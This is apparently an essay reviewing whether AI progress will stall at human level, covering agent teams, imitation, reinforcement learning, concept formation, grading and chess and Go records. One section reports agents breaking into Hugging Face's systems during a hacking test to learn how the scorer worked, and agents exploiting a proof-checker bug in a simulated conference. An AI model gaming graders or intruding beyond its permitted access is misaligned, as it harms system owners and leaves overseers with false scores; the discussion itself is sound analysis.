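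Genewein and colleagues reply that artificial researchers would be much easier to multiply than human ones. A company could run 20 times as many within hours by taking computers off other work. They also estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, so in little more than a year, running 18 times as many would cost what the original number costs today. This would increase the supply of researchers, but experiments would still take time. Also, 18 times as many copies of one researcher might not accomplish what 18 times as many different people did. If the copies all favoured the same ideas, the vote among 101 copies would be the better comparison.

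### Measurements of agent teams

The most careful experiment so far supports both sides. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four team designs on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first design, the agents worked separately and a final step simply joined their results. In the second, a coordinator assigned the work and checked it. In the third, the agents debated as equals. The fourth combined a coordinator with direct contact between agents. Each single agent and each team had the same tools and the same total computing budget.

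| Task | Change in success rate from one agent to a team (worst and best design) |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57 to +81 per cent |
| Finding information on the web | −35 to +9 per cent |
| Common office tasks | −11 to +6 per cent |
| Command-line computer work | −19 to +2 per cent |
| Fixing faults in software | −15 to −2 per cent |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70 to −39 per cent |

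These are relative changes. In financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 35 per cent of the time and the best team 63 per cent. The team did better because its members could read company filings, news and other sources in parallel. Making an object in Minecraft means looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the item, in that order. Teams assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though neither task needed its own agent, and they used much of their budget on messages.

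Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. If this holds generally, copies add most on problems that one system usually fails. But the study covered only six sets of tasks, so it is hard to separate the effect of a high single-agent success rate from that of other features of the tasks. One agent succeeded 57 per cent of the time in Minecraft and 63 per cent on office tasks, yet teams did very badly in Minecraft and about as well as one agent on the office tasks. The statistical model behind the finding explains little more than a third of the variation in performance.

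Because the budgets were equal, each team member had fewer steps than an agent working alone. The experiment therefore shows whether it helps to divide a fixed amount of computing among several agents. Genewein and colleagues instead imagine computing power growing, with every new copy bringing its own supply. A team that did worse than a single agent in the experiment could do better under those conditions. The experiment also varied the design of teams far more than their size, and its newest models date from 2025.

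There is little evidence on how group size affects performance. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which adding agents helped and later ones in which the gains levelled off or reversed as the group grew. Researchers attribute this to duplicated output, too little diversity and coordination overhead, roughly as one would expect from the arithmetic of shared errors and Amdahl's law. The same review finds little systematic work on how team size, coordination overhead and results vary together. Nobody has yet measured how much a group of human-level systems improves as it grows from a hundred members to a million.

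### Whether the gain counts as intelligence

One could object that a system that outperforms people by running faster, remembering more and working as many copies is only better equipped, not more intelligent. A calculator does arithmetic faster than a mathematician, but we don't consider it more intelligent. On this view, people could have had the same thoughts as the system, and could follow them if somebody explained them.

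The boundary between intelligence and equipment is less clear than in the crane example. Widely used IQ tests for adults measure processing speed and working memory, so a person who improved at both would get a higher IQ score. The distinction also makes no difference in many practical matters. For example, a law firm could lose its clients to a competitor with ten thousand fast lawyers of only average ability.

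The distinction matters for predicting where progress would stop. Better equipment allows more tries in less time, so it helps with any problem that a human-level mind has some chance of solving, provided somebody can recognise a correct solution. It doesn't help where the mind has no chance, and it helps little where the only available judges share the system's mistakes. If few of the problems people want solved are of these two kinds, a plateau in the quality of individual minds would matter much less than it seems.

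It also matters for oversight, because people can in principle check work of a familiar kind, though there may be too much of it to check. The Bun port added over a million lines of code, and at 500 lines an hour a reviewer would need about a working year to read them once. To check the code, Sumner relied mainly on the test suite and on copies of the model that had written it.

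## Whether learning from human work stops at human level

Speed and copies would matter most if individual AI systems stopped improving once they had caught up with people. Their training gives a reason to expect this. A large language model first learns to predict text that people wrote. Then people, or tests that people designed, grade its answers, and further training makes well-graded answers more likely. If both the text and the grades come from people, it is hard to see how the model could exceed human level.

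A perfect imitator of human writing would write only as well as people do, and it would think in concepts that people already have. Grading its answers would stop improving it once they were better than the graders could recognise. Even without a hard ceiling, AI systems could advance quickly to the edge of human knowledge and very slowly beyond it, because copying a discovery is much easier than making one. A student can learn calculus in a year, though mathematicians took many centuries to invent it.

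### Outdoing one's teachers by imitating them

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, rejected the claim that a model trained to imitate people cannot surpass them in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that to predict a text well, a model has to understand what produced it, including the writers' thoughts and feelings. A user could then ask the model what somebody with far more insight than any real person would do, and the model could use its understanding of people to work out the answer. He thought this would work fairly well, though not indefinitely.

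He is right that prediction can demand more than human ability. A chemist who reports a melting point only has to read an instrument, but a model that predicts the number before seeing it may need chemistry that she doesn't know. Predicting human text perfectly would therefore require well above human ability, although a real model's size and data limit how close it gets. The extrapolation to an imaginary genius is more doubtful. No such person's writing exists to correct the model's predictions, so the model might produce what ordinary people imagine a genius would say.

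A learner can also beat its teachers in a less mysterious way, if they make different mistakes. Suppose that in some chess position 40 per cent of players find the best move, and the other 60 per cent are spread evenly over ten worse ones. A perfect imitator plays the best move 40 per cent of the time. But language models have a setting called temperature, τ, which changes the probability p of each choice to

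$$p_i(\tau) = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At τ = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. At τ = 0.5 the model plays the best move 82 per cent of the time, and at τ = 0.25 more than 99 per cent. Sampling at a low temperature is in effect a vote among the players whose games the model learned from. Like a vote among copies of one model, it fails when more players make the same mistake than find the best move.

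Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this on chess in *Transcendence*. They proved that a model which copies the average of equally represented teachers can't outdo the best of them at a sampling temperature (τ) of 1. They also trained small language models on the written moves of human games from Lichess, leaving out players rated above a set limit. With teachers rated up to 1,000, the model reached about 1,450 to 1,500 at a temperature close to zero. A player rated 1,450 should score about 93 per cent against one rated 1,000. The model with teachers rated up to 1,300 also reached about 1,500, but the one with teachers rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them.

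Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, presumably those where weak players blunder in different ways. Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of variety in its data. A player rated 1,000 plays like a 1,500 player who makes random slips. Stronger players' mistakes have more in common with one another, so a 1,500 player doesn't play like a 2,000 player who slips at random. Alternatively, about 1,500 may have been the limit for such a small model, which had to follow the game from the text of the moves without seeing a board.

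On either explanation, the result was far below the level of the best human players. It shows that imitation can exceed the teachers, but the gain shrinks as the teachers get better and their mistakes become more alike. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect removes errors and gives no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond a human expert. They also proved that a model can exceed all its teachers if each is good at something different, but such a model gains breadth and may be no better than the best teacher in any one field.

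### Learning without human examples

Human text is also limited. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Villalobos and co-authors (2024) that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. Images, audio and video may last longer, though people probably can't produce them fast enough either. Models can write as much new text as anyone wants, but training each generation on the unselected output of the last can lead to a plateau or a decline, because rare facts and phrasings drop out by chance and later generations don't recover them.

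A model's output is more useful for training when it has been selected. If a model attempts a problem 100 times and a checker keeps the attempts that work, the next model can learn from answers better than the first model's average. Simulators are another source of data. For example, DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent on a very large set of computer-generated tasks and used selected records of the agent's own behaviour to improve it.

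DeepMind's Go programs show how far learning without human examples can go. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict strong players' moves and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero, a year later, used no human games and began with random moves, knowing only the rules. In each position, its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search looked ahead through possible replies to choose among them. The move chosen by the search was usually better than the network's first suggestion, so training the network to match it improved the next search. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee.

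DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted expert moves more accurately than the self-taught one but played worse, so imitating people more closely was not the best way to produce strong play.

Go is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can simulate the game exactly, play millions of games and always tell who won. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out two ways in which language is different. First, a question has vastly more possible answers than a Go position has moves, so a model that began with random words would almost never earn a reward. Second, developers get around this by starting from a model trained on human text, which makes sensible answers likely but also makes the model unlikely to try anything very different from that text.

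### Whether rewards add abilities

Reinforcement learning trains a model with rewards instead of examples. For mathematics and programming, developers use a version in which the model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 (2025) both got much of their skill this way. Because the method doesn't need human solutions, it could in principle make a model more capable than the people whose work it learned from.

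Yue and colleagues asked whether it teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it better at problems it could already solve with luck. They gave models many tries at each problem, up to 1,024 on some tests, and counted the problem as solved if any try succeeded. If training adds abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the original model can't solve in any practical number of tries. For a model with seven billion parameters, these were the results on a set of difficult mathematics problems that it had not seen in training:

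| Training steps | Solved on one try | Solved within 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 10.2 per cent | 69.1 per cent |
| 150 | 25.1 per cent | 68.3 per cent |
| 300 | 27.1 per cent | 66.6 per cent |
| 450 | 28.3 per cent | 63.9 per cent |

Training nearly tripled the success rate on a single try but slightly narrowed the range of problems the model could solve at all. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in other models and in tests of programming and visual reasoning. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, the original model solved 23 given enough tries, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

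Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the original model's rare successes on one test of school mathematics, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it had solved. They concluded that current training methods only help a model find solutions it could already produce, and don't fully achieve even that. With all six training algorithms they compared, the share of problems the trained model solved in one try was more than 40 percentage points below the share the original model solved at least once in 256 tries.

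A small model gained new abilities by learning from a stronger model's written reasoning. But this only passes on abilities the stronger model already had, so it can't explain how the strongest model could get better.

Some later work supports Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after training, and found that the original model could solve all of them within 64 tries. Much of the apparent improvement in short runs came from learning to format answers properly. However, 2,000 further steps of training raised accuracy, ignoring format, from 30 to 41 per cent. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes as a general explanation that early training concentrates on solutions the model already favours, and prolonged training can widen its range again.

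### Problems that the original model never solved

The clearest counterexample comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have read the solutions. On one type of puzzle, a model with four billion parameters solved none of the test puzzles in 128 tries at each.

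Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because there were no successes to reward. Sun and colleagues therefore first gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. After this training, the model occasionally produced a full solution, so they switched to rewarding only full solutions. For about 450 steps the model still solved fewer than 1 per cent of the puzzles, then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100 per cent.

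In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) taught a small model rules for replacing groups of letters with single letters, then rewarded it for reducing a long string to a given letter within a length limit. On hard problems, the limit was too short for the model to apply the rules one at a time. The original model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 tries each, but after reinforcement learning it could solve such problems within 16 tries.

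It did so by inventing shortcuts. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model can turn "bae" into "a" in one step. Abdulsalam and colleagues knew every rule, so they could confirm that the shortcuts were valid and absent from pretraining. In a second experiment, a larger model learned to simplify logic circuits. It correctly used one kind of shortcut in seven of nine cases, although nobody had shown it that shortcut and the training had never required it. But these problems were hard because of the length limit. With room to write out every step, the original models might have solved more of them, so the experiments are better evidence that models can find new methods than that they can solve problems beyond their knowledge.

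The two sides may have tested different problems. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations and then applied reinforcement learning at various levels of difficulty. On problems of the original length, reinforcement learning raised the success rate on the first try but not over 128 tries, as Yue and colleagues had found. Training on slightly longer problems, with 11 to 14 operations, extended the range of problems the models could solve. Training on problems that were much too hard did not, because the models succeeded too rarely to learn from them.

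This suggests that a model could keep improving by training on problems it solves only occasionally, then moving on to harder ones. But the first success can be difficult to get. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found that a model may do every part of a task reliably and still learn nothing from rewards if it never puts the parts together. A modest number of worked examples of the combination enabled it to start learning. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond a model's limit similarly raised its success rate over both one try and 256 tries. If the teacher must already be able to solve the problems, though, these methods can't take the best system past everyone else. Partial credit of the kind Sun and colleagues used doesn't have this drawback.

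On long tasks, a new ability is also hard to distinguish from a more reliable one. A model that gets each of ten steps right 5 per cent of the time almost never completes all ten in one attempt. If training raised its success rate on each step to 90 per cent, it would complete all ten about 35 per cent of the time. The ability was arguably there before training, but it was too unreliable to use.

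None of these experiments involved problems beyond human ability, so they show models learning things that were new to the models but not to people. The limit that Yue and colleagues describe depends on what the original model can do on its luckiest tries, so it could be below or above the level of the best human experts. The AI-produced results that Genewein and colleagues list include mathematical results that no person had published, some with proofs that a computer can check, so in mathematics at least the limit may lie beyond existing human work.

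Yue and colleagues suspect that part of the problem is too little interaction. A model gives one answer and gets one grade, with no chance to see what went wrong and try something else. They suggest training agents that act over many turns and learn from the consequences. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, call this approach the "era of experience" in a 2025 essay. They expect human data to run out as a source of progress and agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

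### Whether AI can form new concepts

Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of *From AGI to ASI*, gives a more philosophical reason to expect a plateau. His "abstraction barrier", as Genewein and colleagues present it, is the hypothesis that AI systems trained mainly on the products of human thought may be unable to go beyond human concepts. People formed the concept of force, for example, by observing and acting on the world, and then put it into words. A language model starts from the words and can combine them in new ways, but Lerchner argues that computation alone can't discover a basic new concept, because connecting physical reality with symbols requires an agent that has experiences.

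If he is right, AI's only advantages over people might be speed and memory, and each system would be at most weakly superhuman in Vinge's sense. Rapid progress on tests would show only that AI was mastering what people already know how to ask and check.

Genewein and colleagues support the hypothesis with a thought experiment about a model trained only on pre-Newtonian science. Such a model seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. But a person who had read the same books and could make no observations would probably fail too. Newton's successors had telescopes and laboratories, so the model's failure may show only that it lacks evidence.

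*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) stresses that Lerchner's main target is the claim that AI systems can be conscious. The philosophical premise limits capability only if one also assumes that forming a useful new concept requires consciousness. Someone could accept that a program's symbols mean nothing to the program and still expect it to find patterns that nobody had noticed, which people could then interpret.

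*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes how Schut and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, for concepts that human players lacked, and then taught those concepts to four top grandmasters. AlphaZero had learned from its own games, so it could not have inherited the concepts from people.

Lerchner could reply that chess comes with its pieces, squares and legal moves already defined, so AlphaZero never had to work out from raw sensory data that pieces exist. The shortcuts that Abdulsalam and colleagues observed were likewise combinations of rules the researchers had supplied. Sun and colleagues found that what their models learned carried over to harder and recombined versions of a problem, but poorly to versions that called for an unconventional approach. The evidence therefore counts against the claim that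 AI can't form any new concepts, but leaves open whether AI can find entirely new basic concepts in data that people haven't already divided up.

A weaker version of the barrier is more plausible. Genewein and colleagues note that new concepts about the physical world are useful only if they survive tests, so AI might advance no faster than experiments allow. This would limit its speed but not stop it at human level, since human science has itself advanced for centuries by testing new concepts.

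### Who can grade the answers

AlphaGo Zero could learn without teachers because the rules of Go determine who won each game. Most work has no rules that settle whether it was done well. Genewein and colleagues call this the "Evaluation Problem" and say that progress may stall, or even reverse, unless somebody can provide fast and detailed feedback on general ability, including at levels where people can no longer judge the answers.

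Human grading does not in itself limit a system to human level, because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. A mediocre chess player, for example, can tell that a move gives checkmate even if they could not have found it. Graders can therefore train a system to outperform them, as long as they choose the better of two answers more often than not. If they consistently prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a right one, more grading makes the system worse.

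Automatic graders have a similar weakness. Their designers anticipate certain kinds of behaviour, and a capable system under pressure to score well may find others. Genewein and colleagues point to recent incidents in which groups of AI agents did this. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI, concluded that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked.

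Other AI systems may be able to help. In the simulated mathematics conference where agents exploited a bug in the proof checker, some other agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott. They had no power to stop the cheating, but the researchers who ran the simulation think these agents could have contained it if they had been given that power. AI referees would also have to resist attempts by the systems they judged to persuade them or collude with them.

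Fields differ greatly in how well they supply their own grades:

| Field | What grades an answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Board games | The rules | None, if the aim is to win |
| Formal proofs | A proof-checking program | Can't tell whether the theorem is worth proving or says what its author meant |
| Software | Tests | Miss faults that nobody thought to test for |
| Experimental science | Measurements | Often slow and expensive |
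| Medicine and public policy | Effects on people | May take years to appear and have many causes |
| Law, management and philosophy | Mostly other people's judgement | The judges may be wrong |

Even the fields at the top of the table differ in the kind of feedback they provide. Sun and colleagues point out that tests can give a program partial credit, whereas grading the intermediate steps of a mathematical argument takes a lot of work. This matters most for the hardest problems, where a system may need partial credit before it can find its first full solution.

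Genewein and colleagues suggest two ways to extend grading beyond human judgement. AI systems could create new tests automatically, for example by competing with one another or setting each other problems. In competition, the standard rises as the competitors improve, as it did for AlphaGo Zero, but somebody still has to decide who won. Or developers could grade systems on open-ended goals such as scientific progress, where success would be convincing but feedback would be rare and slow. Neither approach yet provides a practical test of general superhuman ability.

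The feedback part of the plateau argument is therefore the hardest of the three to answer. If it is right, AI would plateau unevenly, going well beyond people in games, proofs and some programming but staying closer to human level in law or management. The size of that gap depends on whether skills learned in the first group of fields carry over to the second. A model that had learned from mathematics to check its own reasoning might also draft better contracts, but the experiments described here measured progress only on problems with checkable answers.

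## Whether progress has a reason to stop at human level

Training on human text and with human graders could hold AI near human level. Human level could also be a natural stopping point whatever the training method. The usual argument against this is that human level is arbitrary. Food, childbirth and survival shaped how capable human brains became, so it would be a coincidence if machines stopped improving at the same level.

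### The limits evolution worked under

The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. A larger brain would need more food and make birth more dangerous. Brains presumably stopped growing when these disadvantages outweighed the benefits for reproduction, which could have happened before extra size stopped improving thought.

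AI Impacts (2022) points out that neither constraint applies to machines. A supercomputer can fill a warehouse and use as much power as its owner will pay for. Its parts are also faster than the brain's. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern chip completes about two billion cycles, and signals travel roughly a million times faster through optical cable than along a nerve. These figures exaggerate the advantage, since a neuron combines thousands of inputs each time it fires and a chip does much less in one cycle. They also concern speed more than quality of thought. Size matters more for quality, because a larger network can often learn things that a smaller one of the same design cannot.

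Human brains have changed little since long before the first cities, so on an evolutionary timescale people built civilisation almost as soon as they could. If human intelligence is close to the minimum that civilisation requires, it would be odd if it were also close to the maximum possible.

Hassabis holds that brains can in principle learn anything computable. If so, a better mind might only be quicker, but there still seems to be room for differences in quality, because some people could reinvent quantum mechanics within a working life and most could not.

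A better mind might also be physically possible without anyone being able to build it. AI Impacts gives the example of Niagara Falls. The exact movement of its water over the last ten minutes is possible, since it happened, but nobody may ever be able to reproduce it. AI Impacts thinks superhuman AI is different because building it doesn't seem to require such minute control, and because existing systems already do many of the things human minds do. It also expects people to try, since the economic value would be at least on the scale of the global labour market.

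The evolutionary argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that brains mark the limit of intelligence, but it doesn't show where the limits of machines lie. Chips, electricity and data all cost money, and one of them could happen to become too expensive near human level.

### DeepMind's "no human ceiling" assumption

Google DeepMind bases its safety planning on the assumption that AI will keep improving after it matches the most capable human at a given task. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call this the "no human ceiling" assumption in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*.

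Part of Shah and colleagues' evidence is that machines have already passed the best people at several tasks, including chess, Go, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and predicting the structure of proteins. Many of these systems work quite differently from people, so the limits of human methods need not apply to them. Shah and colleagues expect superhuman ability at more and more tasks because AI systems have become more general. Their example is OpenAI's o1, which ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and surpassed PhD-level accuracy on a test of graduate science. They also looked for a principled argument that progress would stop at the level of the best people, and found none.

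The clearly superhuman systems in these examples were specialists, while o1, the generalist, was only approaching expert level, so the examples don't show a generalist surpassing experts. Shah and colleagues admit that their unsuccessful search for a principled reason progress would stop at human level is "somewhat anecdotal" evidence. It would also be harder to report the same result now, because their colleagues at DeepMind have since described two principled but unproven arguments, Lerchner's abstraction barrier and the shortage of feedback on superhuman work.

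A safety plan can reasonably assume that AI progress will continue past human level without being certain that it will. If AI surpasses its overseers, people will be unable to supervise it unaided, so Shah and colleagues plan to have AI eventually do the vast majority of the intellectual work on safety. Some of that preparation would be wasted if progress stopped at human level, but relying on a ceiling that turned out not to exist could do far more harm.

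In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan summarised this assumption as the claim that AI can be smarter and more capable than people. Samuel Albanie, who worked mainly on the plan's assumptions, agreed. The summary is weaker than the assumption, since it could be true even if AI never surpassed people.

Albanie considers it a reasonable bet that AI will keep improving through learning and search as computing power and research effort grow, because past progress came that way and both will probably keep growing. This supports the view that progress won't stop at human level only if extra computing power still makes AI more capable once it reaches that level, as it did in board games.

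### How long programs took to pass people

Chess has the best records. Players' strength is measured in Elo ratings, on which a beginner has about 800 points, an average player 1500 and a professional 2200. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014, the highest rating any person has achieved. Shah and colleagues put the best program at 3643 in 2024. The gap of 761 points gives an expected score of 98.8 per cent, so Carlsen at his peak could expect about one point from 100 games, or two draws and 98 defeats. The figure is approximate, because programs earn their ratings mainly against other programs.

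AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) traces chess programs from one that played at about beginner level in 1957 to Rybka, which in 2006 reached a rating of 2902, higher than any person had achieved by then. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that it was the stronger player overall.

AI took more than 30 years to cross the range of human performance in Go. Katja Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the end of that period to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. A win over one player doesn't prove that AI had passed the best human play, but that October a new version won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke.

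| Task | Range crossed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any person | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than any person | More than 30 years |
| Backgammon | Roughly the same range | About 20 years |
| StarCraft, a video game of strategy | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet, a test of labelling photographs | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

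The backgammon figure comes from Grace's *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), and the StarCraft and ImageNet figures come from AI Impacts. The AI Impacts figures provide no evidence about a ceiling, because they don't extend beyond the performance of the best people.

Chess programs did not slow down as they passed the best humans. From 1957 to 2006 they gained about 2,100 rating points, or 43 a year. From 2006 to 2020 the top rating rose from 2902 to 3558, or 47 points a year. The 1957 rating is uncertain because it comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. But even if it were off by 400 points in either direction, the earlier rate would be between 35 and 51 points a year, so there would still be no sharp slowdown at human level.

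Go programs took decades to cross the range of human ability. Once researchers had found the right method, AlphaGo Zero crossed it within three days of training. In both cases, progress continued past the best human players without a pause.

These records also show that passing through human level can be slow. At 43 points a year, a chess program would take about 16 years to go from a professional's rating to Carlsen's record. If AI crossed the range of human ability in law or engineering at a similar pace, people might work beside roughly human-level systems for a decade or more. Anyone who checked only whether AI had overtaken the best experts could mistake this slow progress for a plateau.

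### Whether games are a fair sample

Grace notes that chess, Go, poker and backgammon programs use different algorithms, but that the games are similar enough that they could all be exceptions. In 2015, machine translation and automatic driving also seemed to be moving gradually through the human range. The few tasks on which machines crossed that range in years rather than decades were mostly easy or narrow, such as arithmetic.

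*Superhuman isn't well specified* adds that many of the abilities people care about resemble persuasion more than chess. A system that could replace a remote worker, for example, would need soft skills that are hard to instil and measure. This matters more for the ceiling on capability than for the speed of progress. The record of machines in games is strong evidence against human level itself being a barrier. It is much weaker evidence against a plateau caused by reliance on human examples and judges, because the best game programs needed neither.

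ImageNet is closer to ordinary work in this respect, because people supplied the labels that count as correct. A program that detected more in a photograph than the labellers did would get no credit for it. Protein structure is a more encouraging case, since predictions can be checked against laboratory measurements. Machines have surpassed people outside games too, where answers can be checked this way.

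General AI might also cross the human range faster than chess programs did. Grace reports that doubling the hardware adds only 30 to 60 Elo points to a chess program, and compares this with a rough estimate of the effect of doubling human brain size. The correlation between brain size and intelligence is about one third, and the standard deviation of brain size is about 10 per cent of the average. A doubling is then about seven standard deviations, which would go with an increase of about two standard deviations in intelligence, or perhaps 300 Elo points.

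Through hardware alone, climbing from a beginner's rating to Carlsen's would take 35 to 69 doublings at the rate chess programs improve, but only seven at the rate estimated for brains. An AI that improved with size as brains seem to would therefore pass through human level quickly. The calculation extrapolates from people of similar brain size to a doubling of brain size that no one has observed, and Grace calls each of the correlations problematic. It is too speculative to be a forecast, but it is a reason not to assume that AI will generally cross the human range as slowly as it did in chess.

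### The narrow-band argument

Others expect AI to cross the human range quickly. They argue that because the least able person's brain has almost the same structure as a genius's, human ability must occupy a very narrow band of possible intelligence. AI that reached the bottom of the band would then pass the top almost at once, leaving nobody time to employ machines of middling ability.

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, rejects this inference. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds. A rocket car that is slow because its fuel tank is broken can be repaired in an afternoon, since it already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one. The first car built from scratch to reach two miles an hour may match the slowest rocket car and still be two centuries of engineering away from being one, so its builder can't assume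 it will soon match the fastest. In the same way, the cleverest people may have better-made copies of the design that everyone shares.

Harmful mutations could produce such a pattern, because new ones keep appearing as natural selection removes old ones, leaving some people less able than others. The spread in ability would look the same whether improving the design was easy or nearly impossible, so engineers can't use it to judge how hard their task is. Grace adds that a dead brain closely resembles a living one, yet no one expects an AI that has surpassed the dead to surpass the living soon afterwards.

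A commenter objected that computers might quickly become better instances of a given design, and that one design might allow a wider range of intelligence than people show. Grace answered that the best AI at any time is by definition the best anyone has designed, and that it would be strange to have a good design but only broken examples.

That answer holds up less well today than the rest of her argument, because developers now often get a better system by training much the same design with more data and computing power. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. Grace's main point still holds, because the similarity of human brains doesn't show how much extra computing power the crossing requires. At that growth rate, the crossing would take about a year if it required four times as much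 computing power, and about five years if it required a thousand times as much.

If the human band were a tiny part of the scale, a limit set by something unrelated to people would be unlikely to fall inside it. In chess, however, the band is wide. Programs have had ratings from about 800 to 3643, and human players occupy 73 per cent of that interval. A ceiling placed at random in the interval would probably fall within the human range, though it would have only a 7 per cent chance of being within 100 points of Carlsen's record. These shares depend on the Elo scale and would shrink if programs improved further. Still, they show that a ceiling somewhere near human level would not be far-fetched, even if human level is an arbitrary point.

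### Whether researchers can build something better than themselves

Progress may slow near human level because humans are doing the engineering. People can easily see what is wrong with a machine that reasons worse than they do, and they have their own minds as a working example of something better. Both advantages disappear once the machine has caught up. Engineers of another species might slow down at their own level for the same reason.

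Games again provide a partial answer. None of AlphaGo's programmers could have beaten Lee Sedol, but they needed only a training method and a reliable score, not the ability to find better moves themselves. Developers are limited by their skill at AI research rather than at the task the AI performs. Large organised groups do that research, so the relevant level would be that of a whole field rather than one clever person.

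If AI can do research, the builders' level rises with each generation. Suppose the first system exceeds its human builders by 10 points on some scale, the system it builds exceeds it by 5, and each later gain is half the one before. The gains would never total more than 20 points, so progress would level off somewhat above human level. If each generation instead exceeded its builders by 10 points, there would be no ceiling. Progress would stop exactly at human level only if the first gain were zero, meaning that human researchers could never build anything better at research than themselves, no matter how many there were or how long they worked. That is possible, but the argument gives no reason to expect such an abrupt stop.

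François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests of reasoning, argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A human brain that grew up without human culture would achieve little, because much of what people call intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, tools, books and institutions. He concluded that nobody could start an intelligence explosion just by designing a better brain, because its surroundings would limit what it could do.

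If Chollet is right, improving the mind alone will bring less than one might expect, but this doesn't place the limit at human level. An AI system's surroundings can include people's software, their laboratories and most of what they have written, and a single system can draw on more of this than any person has time to learn. A limit set by surroundings would therefore be closer to what a civilisation can do than to what an individual can. It would also rise as people and machines add tools and knowledge.

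The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis, the idea that self-improving AI would grow ever faster until it was far more intelligent than people. His reasons include bottlenecks, physical constraints and the tendency of good ideas to become harder to find. These are reasons to doubt a sudden leap to strongly superhuman AI, but even if they are all correct, AI could still slowly surpass the best people. Chess programs came to beat every human player without ever improving explosively.

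*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, who disagreed about whether and when AI that improves AI would set off an intelligence explosion.

### What surveyed researchers expect

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts to suppose that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and then to estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass every person in most professions. The median estimates were 10 per cent within two years and 75 per cent within 30. The remaining 25 per cent covers both slower progress and a lasting plateau.

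*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers that used a more demanding starting point, high-level machine intelligence, which requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. By this definition, AI has already passed human level at the starting point. The median estimate was again a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all tasks two years later. The same answer from a more advanced starting point suggests that respondents were not making fine distinctions.

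Most of the newer figures concern when machines will reach that starting point. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, who gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the next survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The date in that survey was five years earlier, 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. In the first survey, in 2016, it was 2061.

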